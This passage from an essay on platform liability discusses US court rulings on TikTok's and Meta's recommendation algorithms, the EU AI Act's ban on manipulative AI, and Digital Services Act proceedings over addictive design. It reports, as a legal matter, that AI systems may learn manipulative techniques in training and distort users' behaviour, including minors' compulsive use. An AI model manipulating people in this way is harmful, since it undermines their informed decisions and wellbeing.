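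Eight weeks later, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia used *Moody* against a platform. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the mother of ten-year-old Nylah Anderson sued after her daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The court held that TikTok's algorithm was the company's own expression, so Section 230, which covers other people's information, did not protect it. Daily Journal's *Beyond the warning label* notes that Nylah had not searched for the video. The court distinguished TikTok's algorithm from the feeds that *Moody* had set aside because TikTok's also used facts such as a user's age. That distinction is thin, because a user's age is information about the user, not an opinion of TikTok's.

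The court attributed the recommendation to TikTok because the company's system had produced it, although nobody suggested that anyone there wanted to tell a ten-year-old to choke herself. Diamantis would similarly attribute a program's decisions to the company that uses it. Being the speaker doesn't by itself make TikTok liable, so Nylah's mother would still have to prove her case.

A federal appeals court in Virginia reached a different result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). M.P.'s father was one of the nine people Dylann Roof murdered at a church in Charleston in 2015, and she argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise Roof by showing him extremist material. The majority held that sorting and arranging other people's posts is part of what publishers do, whether an editor or an algorithm does it, and that Section 230 barred her claims. Because this reasoning depends on the function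 of ranking, it applies whether or not anyone at Facebook, or the system itself, intended Roof to see those posts.

Platforms can seem inconsistent when they claim a feed as their own speech if a state tries to regulate it, but as other people's speech if somebody sues. The two claims are compatible in principle, because a newspaper's letters page contains other people's opinions in an order the editor chose. But an editor has read the letters, and the more strongly a company argues that no one chose what a user saw, the weaker its claim to have been expressing something.

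### The objective, or the effect

European lawmakers have dealt with intention more explicitly. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

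The words "or the effect" allow a regulator to act without establishing what anyone intended, and the Act's preamble confirms that the provider need not have intended significant harm. The word "purposefully" still seems to require an intention, since it is unclear how a technique could be purposefully manipulative if nobody had the purpose. But the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines accept that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending it. On that reading, the purpose belongs to the technique, which is close to Pepp and co-authors' idea that a system can manipulate people if its influence on them helps to explain its behaviour. A feed that merely ranks quarrels highly would probably fall outside the ban, because someone would still have to show a manipulative technique, a changed decision and significant harm.

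The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, is more likely to cover such a feed. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks from the "design or functioning" of their services, including their algorithms, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May, partly over addictive design. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law through infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender system. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. The finding did not decide the case, and TikTok rejected it.

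The features are nearly the same as in Los Angeles, but the Commission could include the recommender system, which the jury had to leave out. It also didn't have to find anyone who was harmed, or prove that TikTok wanted children to stay up. This is effectively Graff's view, enforced by a regulator. The company's state of mind matters later, when the Commission considers a fine, because it may fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover only if the platform broke the rules "intentionally or negligently".

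The EU's duty to assess risks also gives companies less to gain from not looking for them. The American doctrine of wilful blindness applies only to companies that already suspect something. In the EU, a very large platform has to look for serious risks at least once a year, and leaving them out of the assessment can itself be a breach. Once its staff have written the assessment, they will also find it much harder to claim that they didn't know about the risks it describes.
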